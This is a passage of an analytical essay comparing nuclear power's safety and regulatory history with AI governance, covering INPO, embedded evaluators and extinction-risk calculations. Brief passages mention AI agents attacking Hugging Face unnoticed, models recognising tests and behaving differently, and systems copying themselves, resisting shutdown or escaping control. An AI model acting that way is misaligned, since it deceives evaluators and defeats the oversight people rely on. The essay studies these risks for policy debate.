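Makarin and colleagues did try to estimate that loss. They compared the growth of nuclear power across countries before and after Chernobyl and concluded that the accident led to 389 fewer plants. Using satellite measurements from 2001 onwards, they found that haze over the nearest city fell by nearly a fifth after a nuclear plant opened. They used the drop in haze to estimate the drop in fine particles and the resulting gain in life expectancy, which came to about 816,000 years of life saved per plant. Together, the two results imply a loss of 318 million years of life. Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024) presented the study to a wide audience as evidence of Chernobyl's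 deadly legacy.

Their draft warns that the number "should not be interpreted literally", and this is good advice. If each death from air pollution shortens a life by about ten years, 318 million years of life is about 32 million deaths. That is 17 times as many as Kharecha and Hansen estimate all the world's reactors prevented in 39 years, even though there are roughly as many reactors today as the 389 missing plants. It is also surprising that a new reactor would reduce the haze over one city so much, since it feeds a grid that may cover a whole country.

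The estimate of how many plants were never built is also doubtful. Extending the earlier trend gives the United States another 173 plants, but American orders had stopped more than seven years before Chernobyl. Marginal Revolution blames Chernobyl for ending American construction, but the accident can at most have helped prolong an existing slump.

Still, it is useful to ask what 389 more reactors would have done. If they had opened at a steady pace over 38 years, they would have run for about 7,400 reactor-years and produced some 49,000 terawatt-hours at today's average output. The benefit depends on what they replaced:

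| Electricity replaced | Deaths avoided |
|---|---|
| All coal | 1.4 million |
| Half coal, half gas | 760,000 |
| All gas | 140,000 |
| Wind, solar or hydropower | close to none |

At the observed rate of one severe accident per 6,700 reactor-years, the extra reactors would be expected to have about one severe accident. Even if it had killed 60,000 people, the top of the table's range for Chernobyl, the extra reactors would have saved more lives than they took in each of the first three rows. They might also have allowed some old reactors to close sooner. Makarin and colleagues found that democracies kept older plants running after Chernobyl because they lacked new ones, and that older plants have more incidents, so building fewer reactors doesn't reduce the danger proportionally.

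At Vogtle's price of $15,700 per kilowatt, 389 reactors of 1,000 megawatts each would cost about $6.1 trillion. That is around $4 million for each death avoided if they replaced coal and $44 million if they replaced gas, without subtracting the value of their electricity. American agencies usually value preventing a death at about $10 million, so replacing coal would be worthwhile even at Vogtle's price, but replacing gas might not be. Cheaper reactors would have made the case for nuclear power much stronger, so it matters a lot whether regulation made them expensive.

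In some places, including the United States in the early 1980s, the alternative to nuclear power was probably coal. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian 2023) reports that nuclear capacity reduces the number of coal-fired plants. But many of the cancelled American reactors would have served demand that never appeared, and more recent ones would often have competed with gas. A loss of several hundred thousand lives worldwide is plausible, and over a million is possible, but neither figure is measured the way the German and Japanese losses are.

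Strict rules for reactors could lead to these deaths only if governments also let the coal plants that ran instead pollute. Deaths per terawatt-hour from American coal fell by about 90% in under twenty years, partly because regulators made plant owners install equipment that engineers had known how to build since the 1970s. If governments had required this equipment everywhere by 1980, the stall in nuclear power would have killed far fewer people.

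## Whether accidents cause the strict rules that industries fear

The accelerationists' and safety advocates' lessons are compatible if accidents cause harsh rules. On this third reading, a careless company has an accident, the public stops trusting the whole industry, and politicians impose rules so heavy that the technology stalls. A company that wants light regulation should therefore spend heavily on safety early. Techdirt's reply to Andreessen made roughly this argument. CNAS (2025), a Washington national security think tank, blames Japan's and Germany's reactions to Fukushima for a shortage of nuclear power that now holds back AI development.

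This argument appeals to self-interest, but self-interest may not be enough to make a single company pay for safety. Suppose five AI companies would each lose $20 billion if any one of them caused a serious accident. Each could spend $500 million a year on a safeguard that lowers its own yearly chance of causing one by a percentage point. A company that acts alone saves an average of $200 million a year, so the safeguard isn't worth buying. If all five buy it, each spends $500 million a year and saves an average of about $1 billion. The companies therefore have a reason to police one another.

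### What changed after Three Mile Island

US support for nuclear power fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979, according to Bhardwaj's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*. The surveys were two years apart, so some of the fall may have come before the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979. Even after the accident, Maine voters decided by about three to two in September 1980 to keep the state's only reactor running.

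The NRC stopped granting operating licences for almost a year and in 1980 adopted a long plan of changes. Plants had to install one instrument that showed whether a relief valve had actually closed and another that showed how near the cooling water was to boiling. Each shift needed an engineer trained to advise the operators in an emergency. The NRC also began requiring emergency plans for people within about ten miles, a rule that later helped keep Shoreham closed.

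The accident led to stricter rules, though many of them addressed faults it had exposed. The rules were expensive for owners with half-built plants. But by 1979 orders for new plants had already dried up and regulators had been tightening the rules for years, so an industry can evidently face strict rules without a disaster.

Germany is a better example of an accident changing policy, but it also shows that being careful doesn't always protect a company from the effects of an accident in another country. In late 2010 the German government extended the working lives of the country's reactors. It reversed that decision within months of Fukushima, although German operators had done nothing wrong in the meantime. Italy's voters likewise turned against nuclear power in 1987, the year after Chernobyl, and the country closed its remaining reactors.

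### How INPO works

American utilities understood this danger quickly. In December 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private organisation that inspects its members' plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other*, because one more bad accident anywhere could have ruined all the utilities.

About every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers from other utilities spends roughly two weeks at a plant, watching people work and looking for bad habits as well as broken rules. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. The public never sees the rating, but the company's chief executive does, and so do other chief executives at INPO's annual meeting. A low rating is embarrassing there, and it can also raise the company's insurance premiums, since the industry's mutual insurer considers ratings when it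 sets them.

Peer pressure sometimes failed to make a company fix its plant. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, acted only after the NRC ordered the plant to shut down in March 1987, having learned that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's directors that the management was at fault, and the two top executives left the following year.

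The NRC also relies on INPO, especially to approve training programmes. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, calls the two organisations complementary in Futurism's *There's a Glaring Safety Problem With Nuclear Energy Startups*. INPO membership is voluntary. Until recently every nuclear operator had joined, but only one of nine new reactor companies has. Morris says this is because businesses question any expense that doesn't directly help them make money. AI companies are more like start-ups racing to sell a new product than like the old utilities, so this is a bad sign for anyone hoping to create an INPO for AI.

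### Safer and more productive

A plant's capacity factor is the electricity it produces as a share of what it would produce running at full power all year. The American average was 56% in 1980, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000. For a 1,000-megawatt reactor, the rise from 56% to 88% adds 2.8 terawatt-hours a year, worth more than $100 million at $40 per megawatt-hour. Over the same period, sudden automatic shutdowns at a typical reactor fell from about seven a year to less than one.

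The two improvements go together because a shutdown stresses equipment, tests the operators and stops the plant from earning money. A good safety record also helped owners with the regulator. In 2000 the NRC began extending reactors' original 40-year licences by 20 years, and nearly the whole fleet has since received an extension. This is some of the best evidence that careful operation can win an industry better treatment.

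It's harder to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. Every American operator belonged to it, so there are no non-members to compare them with. Most of the fall in sudden shutdowns came in the 1980s. That timing fits INPO's inspections, but it fits the NRC's new rules and the operators' growing experience equally well. Output rose most in the 1990s, more than a decade after INPO began.

The economist Catherine Hausman studied another possible cause in 2014. Starting in the late 1990s, utilities with state-regulated prices sold or transferred about half the country's reactors to companies that sold power at market prices. Some officials feared that the new owners would neglect safety for profit. Hausman compared these reactors with the others before and after the change, and found that their output rose and their safety improved.

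INPO and the NRC oversaw all the reactors in her study, so neither can explain the difference between the two groups. The most likely explanation is that a company selling at market prices loses money whenever its reactor stops, whereas a regulated utility could often pass the cost on to customers. The profit motive may therefore explain some of what INPO's admirers attribute to peer review. But her data mostly cover frequent, minor events, so they can't show whether meltdowns became less likely.

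Peer review also missed some risks. An international version of INPO was reviewing plants around the world before 2011, and TEPCO belonged to it. Its reviewers examined how people ran a plant and largely took the design for granted, so checking the site's height above the sea was not part of their job. They began reviewing design and preparation for severe accidents only after Fukushima.

### An INPO for AI

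David Victor, a professor of public policy at the University of California, San Diego, proposed an AI version of INPO in September 2026. He sits on INPO's advisory board, as he discloses in his Los Angeles Times article. He wants a few big companies working in the United States to form a consortium whose experts would inspect every member. Other companies and countries could join later.

Victor separates the job of learning about new risks and teaching companies to avoid them from the job of setting binding rules and punishing those who break them. He thinks INPO succeeded because it stuck to the first job and had the industry's best experts. AI companies will be reluctant to lend one another their key engineers, so he suggests that the consortium hire its own from the many who worry about AI safety.

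Bhardwaj, writing in October, also sees AI companies as one another's hostages, partly because a disaster at one would hurt them all, and partly because if one releases a dangerous model, others will feel they must follow. Their shared reputation gives companies a reason to restrain a reckless member, but competition pushes them to copy it. American utilities in 1979 hardly felt that competitive pressure, because most had a monopoly in their own area and lost no customers by helping a neighbour.

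AI companies have begun something similar. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body modeled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers (Taha, *AI Safety Fears Rise As OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Work On Self-Regulatory Body*). Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller Canadian company Cohere, accused the big American developers of forming a "cartel". His suspicion is reasonable, since established companies could write rules that only they can afford to follow, though utilities without competitors had much less to gain from doing so.

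FINRA is also less voluntary than it sounds, because federal law requires most brokers to belong to it and a government agency oversees it. Victor acknowledges in KPBS's *What can nuclear power's past tell us about AI safety?* that nearly every successful case of self-regulation had a government ready to impose something harsher, and he considers the lack of such a threat in Washington a huge risk. This is the weakest part of his proposal, because the INPO model depends on a regulator like the NRC, and he expects the AI companies to manage without one. He suggests that fear of lawsuits might partly replace fear of regulators. It might, though courts usually act after the harm has happened.

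### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei has proposed embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company with roughly an employee's access. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to give them permanent access and let them publish without its editorial control. They would check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to, according to a quotation in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. They would also examine how the company trains its models.

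In October Anthropic began giving such access to METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company. Victor still thinks the evaluators lack "needed independence". INPO also gets its money from the companies it inspects, but no single utility can dismiss it, whereas an AI company can presumably decline to renew an evaluator's invitation. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes including embedded evaluators in legislation, which would meet part of this objection.

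OpenAI has moved more slowly. Altman promised to match Anthropic, and in November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman pledged.

Secrecy is a problem for all these schemes. INPO keeps its findings confidential so that plant staff will speak frankly, and in 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold INPO reports from a campaign group. Outsiders therefore can't check whether INPO's ratings are accurate. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a steel lining about a centimetre thick to hold in the cooling water. INPO and the NRC had visited the plant for years without finding the damage. The NRC published investigations of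 its own failure, but the public couldn't compare the damage with INPO's ratings of the plant.

AI companies have more reason than nuclear companies to keep secrets from one another. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

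That is a serious reason. McCandlish also points out that the review began before the embedded-evaluator scheme and is separate from it. METR also published more than INPO does, including a description of what it couldn't discuss. But American nuclear power has a public regulator as well as a private one. Without a government inspector who can see the removed evidence, people have to trust METR's judgement and Anthropic's choice of what to remove.

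### Waiting for an AI Chernobyl

Stuart Russell says the head of an AI company told him that governments won't step in to regulate AI until there is a "Chernobyl-scale disaster", and that this is the best case. Gardels's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* quotes Russell describing the alternative, in which governments stay out and a larger, perhaps irreversible catastrophe follows later. NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World* reports a shorter version that Russell had told earlier at a conference in New Delhi. The prediction is one unnamed person's opinion, reported at second hand.

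In *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, Gilman reports that when Russell was asked what such a disaster might look like, he suggested a cyberattack that shuts down a national power grid or freezes a country's financial system for weeks. People who depend on hospitals and deliveries of medicine would die. Russell also mentioned an engineered disease.

Nuclear history only partly supports the executive's prediction. The Three Mile Island accident harmed few people, if any, but still changed American rules within about a year, so an accident can lead to new rules without being as severe as Chernobyl. After Chernobyl, the authorities modified the other reactors of that type and kept many running. The last one at Chernobyl ran until December 2000. Governments' responses seem to depend on politics at least as much as on the damage.

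Governments can also act before a disaster, though their restrictions may not last. Gilman reports that the US Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend its Fable 5 model three days after release because the model could carry out cyberattacks. The department lifted the restrictions a couple of weeks later.

A bigger weakness in the third reading is that it assumes an industry will survive its first accident and learn from it. The containment held at Three Mile Island, and the utilities founded INPO nine months later. An AI system that escaped human control might leave nobody able to set up a similar body. Russell therefore argues that slowing down is not enough. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he compares it to driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. He wants companies to be allowed to proceed only if they show that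 their systems are safe, as aircraft manufacturers must before their planes carry passengers.

INPO is a poor precedent for acting that early, because the utilities created it only after a core had melted. Victor doubts that any AI incident so far is serious enough to prompt a similar effort. He suggests genetic engineering as a precedent for risks that come from inventing a technology rather than operating it. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, although nobody had been hurt. Two years later the US government issued safety guidelines, and most of the scientists followed them because the government funded their research.

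## Which features of nuclear power carry over to AI

Accelerationists expect strict AI rules to repeat the losses of nuclear power, and safety advocates expect that trusting AI developers will lead to accidents like those at nuclear plants. Each prediction holds only if AI shares the features of nuclear power that caused those losses or accidents. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, many of them about weapons and treaties. The differences they often mention are that AI is software, it develops very fast, private companies lead the work, and governments don't agree on its dangers.

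The point about private companies applies much more to the atomic bomb than to American power stations, most of which belonged to private utilities. Hatz argues that even dissimilar cases can teach something, because finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful. That is a good reason to study the comparison, but using nuclear power to forecast what will happen with AI requires closer similarity between the two.

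| Feature | Nuclear power | Advanced AI | Whose lesson the difference weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Tens of thousands of deaths | Possibly everyone | Accelerationists' |
| Local, visible failures | Mostly | Not necessarily | Accelerationists' |
| Knowledge of how it works | Good | Poor | Both |
| Failure data | Three famous accidents in 20,000 reactor-years | Many small failures, no catastrophe | Both |
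| Cost and length of a build | Interest over 5 to 15 years | Months for a model | Accelerationists' |
| Copying | Slow and expensive | Nearly free | Both |
| Substitutes during a delay | Coal and gas | People and older models | Accelerationists', for most uses |
| Rivalry between states | Mild | Intense | Safety advocates' |

### How bad it could get, and who would notice

Even 60,000 eventual deaths from Chernobyl, a high estimate, would be less than a hundred-thousandth of the world's population. A reactor holds a fixed amount of fuel, its fallout thins out with distance, and a melted core can't cause a meltdown on another continent. People who fear extinction from AI imagine a system that copies itself and resists being switched off. If such a system is possible, knowing that the world could have tolerated a few more reactor accidents doesn't help much.

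The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, who studies the International Atomic Energy Agency, notes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima to demonstrate its danger. Accelerationists can reasonably ask for better evidence of that danger, but they can't get it from the safety record of reactors.

Reactor accidents are also hard to hide. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected Chernobyl's fallout before the Soviet government announced the accident. By contrast, OpenAI did not recognise its own agents' attack on Hugging Face until Hugging Face disclosed it. If an AI failure can spread before anyone notices it, regulators have less chance to correct a rule that was too weak.

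### What engineers know and can count

In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the remark the next day and sketched the idea of a nuclear chain reaction, according to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). The paper places AI at a similar stage. If that is right, AI is closer to nuclear physics before the first reactor than to the reactor industry of the 1970s.

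An engineer in the 1970s could calculate how much heat a reactor core would produce an hour after shutdown, but nobody can calculate how a new AI model will behave when it works alone for a month. This difference may weaken both the lesson about overregulation and the lesson about overconfidence. Regulators who don't understand a machine are likely to write some useless rules, as accelerationists fear, but nobody can yet say which rules those are. Safety advocates can't count on inspectors finding a warning that managers have ignored, because an AI company's files might not contain one.

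AI developers have one advantage, because they can test a model thousands of times a day. If it passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, they can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 3 times in 10,000. Getting the same assurance about a reactor's yearly chance of core damage would take 10,000 reactor-years without an accident. But if people used the model 100 million times a day, a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 would still allow up to 30,000 failures a day. The test result also means little if the model can recognise a test and behave differently.

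Outsiders can check some of an AI developer's assurances much sooner than they could check a reactor builder's, so the nuclear precedent for false assurances is a little less alarming. But accelerationists have nothing like the decades of operating records that show how few people reactors have killed.

### Building, copying and going without

Suppose a company borrows $1 billion at 8% to train a model and then waits three months for a regulator's approval. The wait adds $20 million in interest, or 2%. For a reactor that takes fifteen years to build, interest at the same rate adds 81%. The interest that made delay so damaging to nuclear power is therefore a much smaller problem for AI models, although it could still matter for the data centres that run them.

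The company would worry more about competitors. If a rival's model is likely to overtake its own in nine months, a three-month wait uses up a third of its time in the lead. The wait hurts the company, but it hurts customers much less if they can buy the rival's model instead.

A mistaken delay is easier to reverse in AI than in nuclear power because AI models can be copied. Western countries lost suppliers and skilled workers when they stopped building reactors, so they couldn't restart the industry by repealing a rule. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, point out that anyone can copy digital code perfectly at no cost. A company could store a finished model and release it worldwide the day a government lifted its restrictions.

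A regulator can close a reactor but can't recall an AI model after its files have leaked. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests controlling the hardware instead, and compares computing power to uranium, since both require large investments and can serve safe or harmful purposes. Hatz notes that the paper acknowledges two weaknesses in this comparison. Chips give off no radiation for inspectors to detect, and the release of a trained model has no direct nuclear parallel. Unlike reactors, which differ from one another, all copies of a model have the same flaws, so one unforeseen situation could make them all fail together.

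When utilities built fewer reactors, some burned coal instead, and the smoke killed people. When a company delays an AI model, most customers keep using the previous one, which does them no new harm. The delay leads to deaths only if the new model would have saved lives in a way that people and older models can't, such as by finding a cure sooner. But a rule meant to restrict one dangerous ability, like designing viruses, may also delay medical uses of the same model. Nuclear regulators seldom faced that problem, because a power reactor does little besides make electricity.

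Rivalry between states mostly weakens the safety advocates' lesson. Closing its reactors cost Germany money and increased its pollution, but it didn't make China's reactors a threat to Germany. If advanced AI brings military power, a country that restrains its own companies may let another country take the lead, which would move the danger abroad without reducing it. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which investment in safety can increase the risk, because it encourages competitors to deploy immature systems sooner. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that states deter one another by threatening to sabotage any attempt at AI dominance, an idea that comes from nuclear weapons strategy and has no counterpart in the history of civilian nuclear power.

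### Alexander's gambler

In his reply to Aaronson, Scott Alexander accepted that opponents of nuclear power had done great harm. He thought building reactors at full speed might have caused one or two more Chernobyls but would have saved tens of thousands of people a year from air pollution. But he didn't think the same reasoning applied to AI.

He first argued that people may judge a technology on its particulars. For example, a terrorist building a laboratory to make a supervirus can't defend it by pointing out that fears of new technology are usually exaggerated. One reader objected that anti-nuclear activists had also believed their case was special. This is a fair objection, and answering it requires checking the particulars. Scientists can estimate how many people the fallout from a reactor might kill, but they have no agreed way to calculate the chance that AI kills everyone.

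Alexander's main argument uses a gambler who starts with $1,000 and can bet once a day at even money, winning 75% of the time. Every dollar staked returns $1.50 on average, so it is tempting to stake everything. The Kelly criterion, named after the American researcher John Kelly, instead picks the fraction of wealth, f, that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. For this bet, the gambler maximises:

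0.75 × log(1 + f) + 0.25 × log(1 − f)

The answer is f = 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, or half of whatever the gambler has that day. After five bets the two strategies compare like this:

| | Stake everything | Stake half |
|---|---|---|
| Average result | $7,594 | $3,052 |
| Most likely result | $0 | $2,531 |
| Chance of ending with more than $1,000 | 24% | 63% |

The gambler who stakes everything has a 76% chance of ruin (1 − 0.75⁵). The high average comes entirely from the 24% chance of ending with $32,000. Alexander concludes that society should bet often on science but never stake everything. If it tries ten technologies like nuclear power, each with an even chance of going badly, it will suffer some accidents but end up much richer. It would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving ten technologies that each had an even chance of killing everyone.

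Many readers objected to those odds, which Alexander had simply assumed. At the 2% risk that Aaronson said he might accept, the chance of surviving ten such technologies is 82%, which still leaves an 18% chance of extinction, a lot to accept for ten technologies. At a risk of one in 1,000, the chance of survival is 99%. The example shows how risks add up, but it is not evidence of how large the risk from AI is.

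Another reader thought the Kelly criterion supported AI research, because it recommends many small bets that grow as long as they keep paying off. Developers could build a modest system, see how it behaves, and then build a bigger one. This works if modest systems reveal the dangers of bigger ones. Alexander doubts that they will, because a faulty AI might behave well until it could do serious damage.

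### How much extinction risk is worth taking

The objection about utility is more serious. Kelly's stake is ideal for someone whose satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth. A person who values every extra dollar equally should stake everything each time, however likely ruin becomes. On a logarithmic scale, having nothing is infinitely bad, so choosing that scale already rules out staking everything. It also isn't obvious that a rule for a long series of money bets should apply to a decision about human lives that people may face only once.

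Economists have tried to make these assumptions explicit. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. He values a year of an average American's life at about six times what that person consumes in a year. The 1% risk then counts as a loss of 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so using AI is worthwhile. At a 2% risk, the loss is 12%, which exceeds the gain, so society should stop using AI at once. Jones made up both risk figures to show how sensitive the answer is to the level of risk.

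As people get richer, their lives become more valuable relative to extra consumption, and eventually the risk is no longer worth taking. With logarithmic utility, this happens after 40 years, when people consume 55 times as much and have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value faster, they should stop after four and a half years, after running a total extinction risk of 4%.

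Kelly's gambler and Jones's society both have logarithmic utility, but the gambler is cautious because ruin is infinitely bad, while the society is reckless because Jones treats extinction as a large but finite loss. To reach his conclusion, Alexander therefore needs a reason to treat extinction as worse than the sum of the individual deaths. Jones acknowledges that many people think it is, and says this could justify more caution.

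Growiec and Prettner get much lower limits with different assumptions. In a case they consider reasonable, with growth of 30% a year, society should accept a one-off extinction risk of at most about 0.28%. (One sentence in the paper misprints this as 0.0028%.) With logarithmic utility, the limit rises to 45%. Longer lives can matter more than faster growth. In a second model, Jones finds a limit of about 5% when AI only speeds up growth, and 29% when it also halves the death rate.

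### Is abstaining also a bet?

One of Alexander's readers argued that refusing to develop a technology is the real all-or-nothing bet, because it gives up every possible benefit. Bostrom (2026) makes a similar argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares developing superintelligence to a risky operation for a patient with severe heart disease, and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and AI far more capable than people might cure diseases and ageing.

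Bostrom supposes that a successful AI launch would raise the average person's remaining life from 40 years to 1,400. Launching immediately would increase life expectancy unless the chance of killing everyone exceeded 97% (1 − 40 ÷ 1,400). This simple model compares only launching now with never launching. When he allows for safety research during a delay, waiting is often better, usually for less than ten years. The longest waits make sense when safety improves slowly but steadily, because fast progress soon removes most of the risk and negligible progress makes waiting pointless. He also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

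Bostrom's calculations count only people who are already alive. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish researcher Olle Haggstrom objects that this leaves out future generations, and that Bostrom ignores what people want and whether they have consented. The objection about consent is especially strong, because a heart patient chooses the operation, whereas a few companies could make the decision about AI for everyone. Abstaining is not quite an all-or-nothing choice, since governments can lift a ban after ten years, though that would be too late for the people who had died in the meantime.

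### What a year's delay has to buy

Suppose a safety rule delays by one year a technology that would save a million lives a year. If the technology might also kill all 8 billion people, the rule saves more lives than it costs only if it reduces the chance of that by more than:

1,000,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 1 in 8,000

If the worst possible accident would kill 20,000 people, no reduction in its risk could justify a delay that leads to a million deaths. Even a rule that prevented an otherwise certain accident would save only 20,000 lives, which could justify a delay of about a week.

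A reduction of 1 in 8,000 sounds easy to achieve, but a rule can't remove more risk than there is:

| Assumed chance of killing everyone | Expected deaths | Share of the risk the rule must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 million | 0.125% |
| 1% | 80 million | 1.25% |
| 0.1% | 8 million | 12.5% |
| 1 in 8,000 | 1 million | All of it |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | No rule is enough |

The answer also depends on whether the rule works. Suppose the risk is 1% and a successful rule would cut it by a tenth, saving 8 million lives on average. If an unsuccessful rule doesn't change the risk, the rule needs more than a 12.5% chance of success to justify the delay. But if an unsuccessful rule increases the risk by a tenth, perhaps by driving development to less careful companies, it needs more than a 56% chance. Accelerationists can therefore oppose a particular rule even if they accept a fairly high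 estimate of the risk.

Nuclear history is a better guide to the effects of safety rules than to the size of AI's risks. The rules that followed the Browns Ferry fire fixed a real weakness, but the Three Mile Island commission believed that other rules led companies to mistake compliance for safety. AI regulation will probably include both kinds of rule.

The result also depends on the assumed benefit. If AI could prevent all 170,000 daily deaths, a year's delay would lead to 62 million deaths, and the rule would have to reduce the chance of extinction by about 1 in 130 to make up for them. Counting future generations lowers the required reduction, because extinction would then mean the loss of far more than 8 billion lives. Bostrom cites his earlier work showing that, on this view, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely.

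### Who draws which lesson

Someone who wants more reactors and stricter AI rules can therefore apply the same standard to both. Alexander, Yudkowsky and Soares favour nuclear power and fear that AI could kill everyone. Khlaaf and Guerra want strict AI rules for nearly the opposite reason, since they think strict rules made reactors safe. A commenter who claimed to have worked on regulation in both industries agreed with them, and credited public hostility to nuclear power for its close supervision.

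Governments slowed nuclear power without stopping computers, so political resistance to one technology does not always spread to others. This counts against the view of some technology enthusiasts, who distrust distinctions between technologies because they think a warning about AI will also slow housing, energy and medicine.

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether people's existing views determine which lesson they draw from nuclear power. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) reports that people's political leanings, trust in institutions and experience with technology influence whether they see rules as protective or burdensome. *From tools to thieves* (2025) collected more than 12,000 metaphors that Americans used for AI over a year and found 20 common ones, with clear differences between demographic groups. Differences between men's and women's metaphors helped explain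 why women may trust AI less. These findings make it plausible that people draw the nuclear lesson that fits their views, but neither study tested comparisons with nuclear power.

It can be reasonable to choose an analogy that fits an existing view. Someone who already thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone has good reason to consider the low death toll from reactors irrelevant, and someone who puts the chance at one in a million has equally good reason to worry about another stalled technology. But it would be a mistake for either to then cite the analogy as evidence for their estimate. Researchers could look for this mistake by asking people how dangerous they think AI is, teaching them about both the cost of reactors and the accidents, and checking whether anyone's estimate changes.
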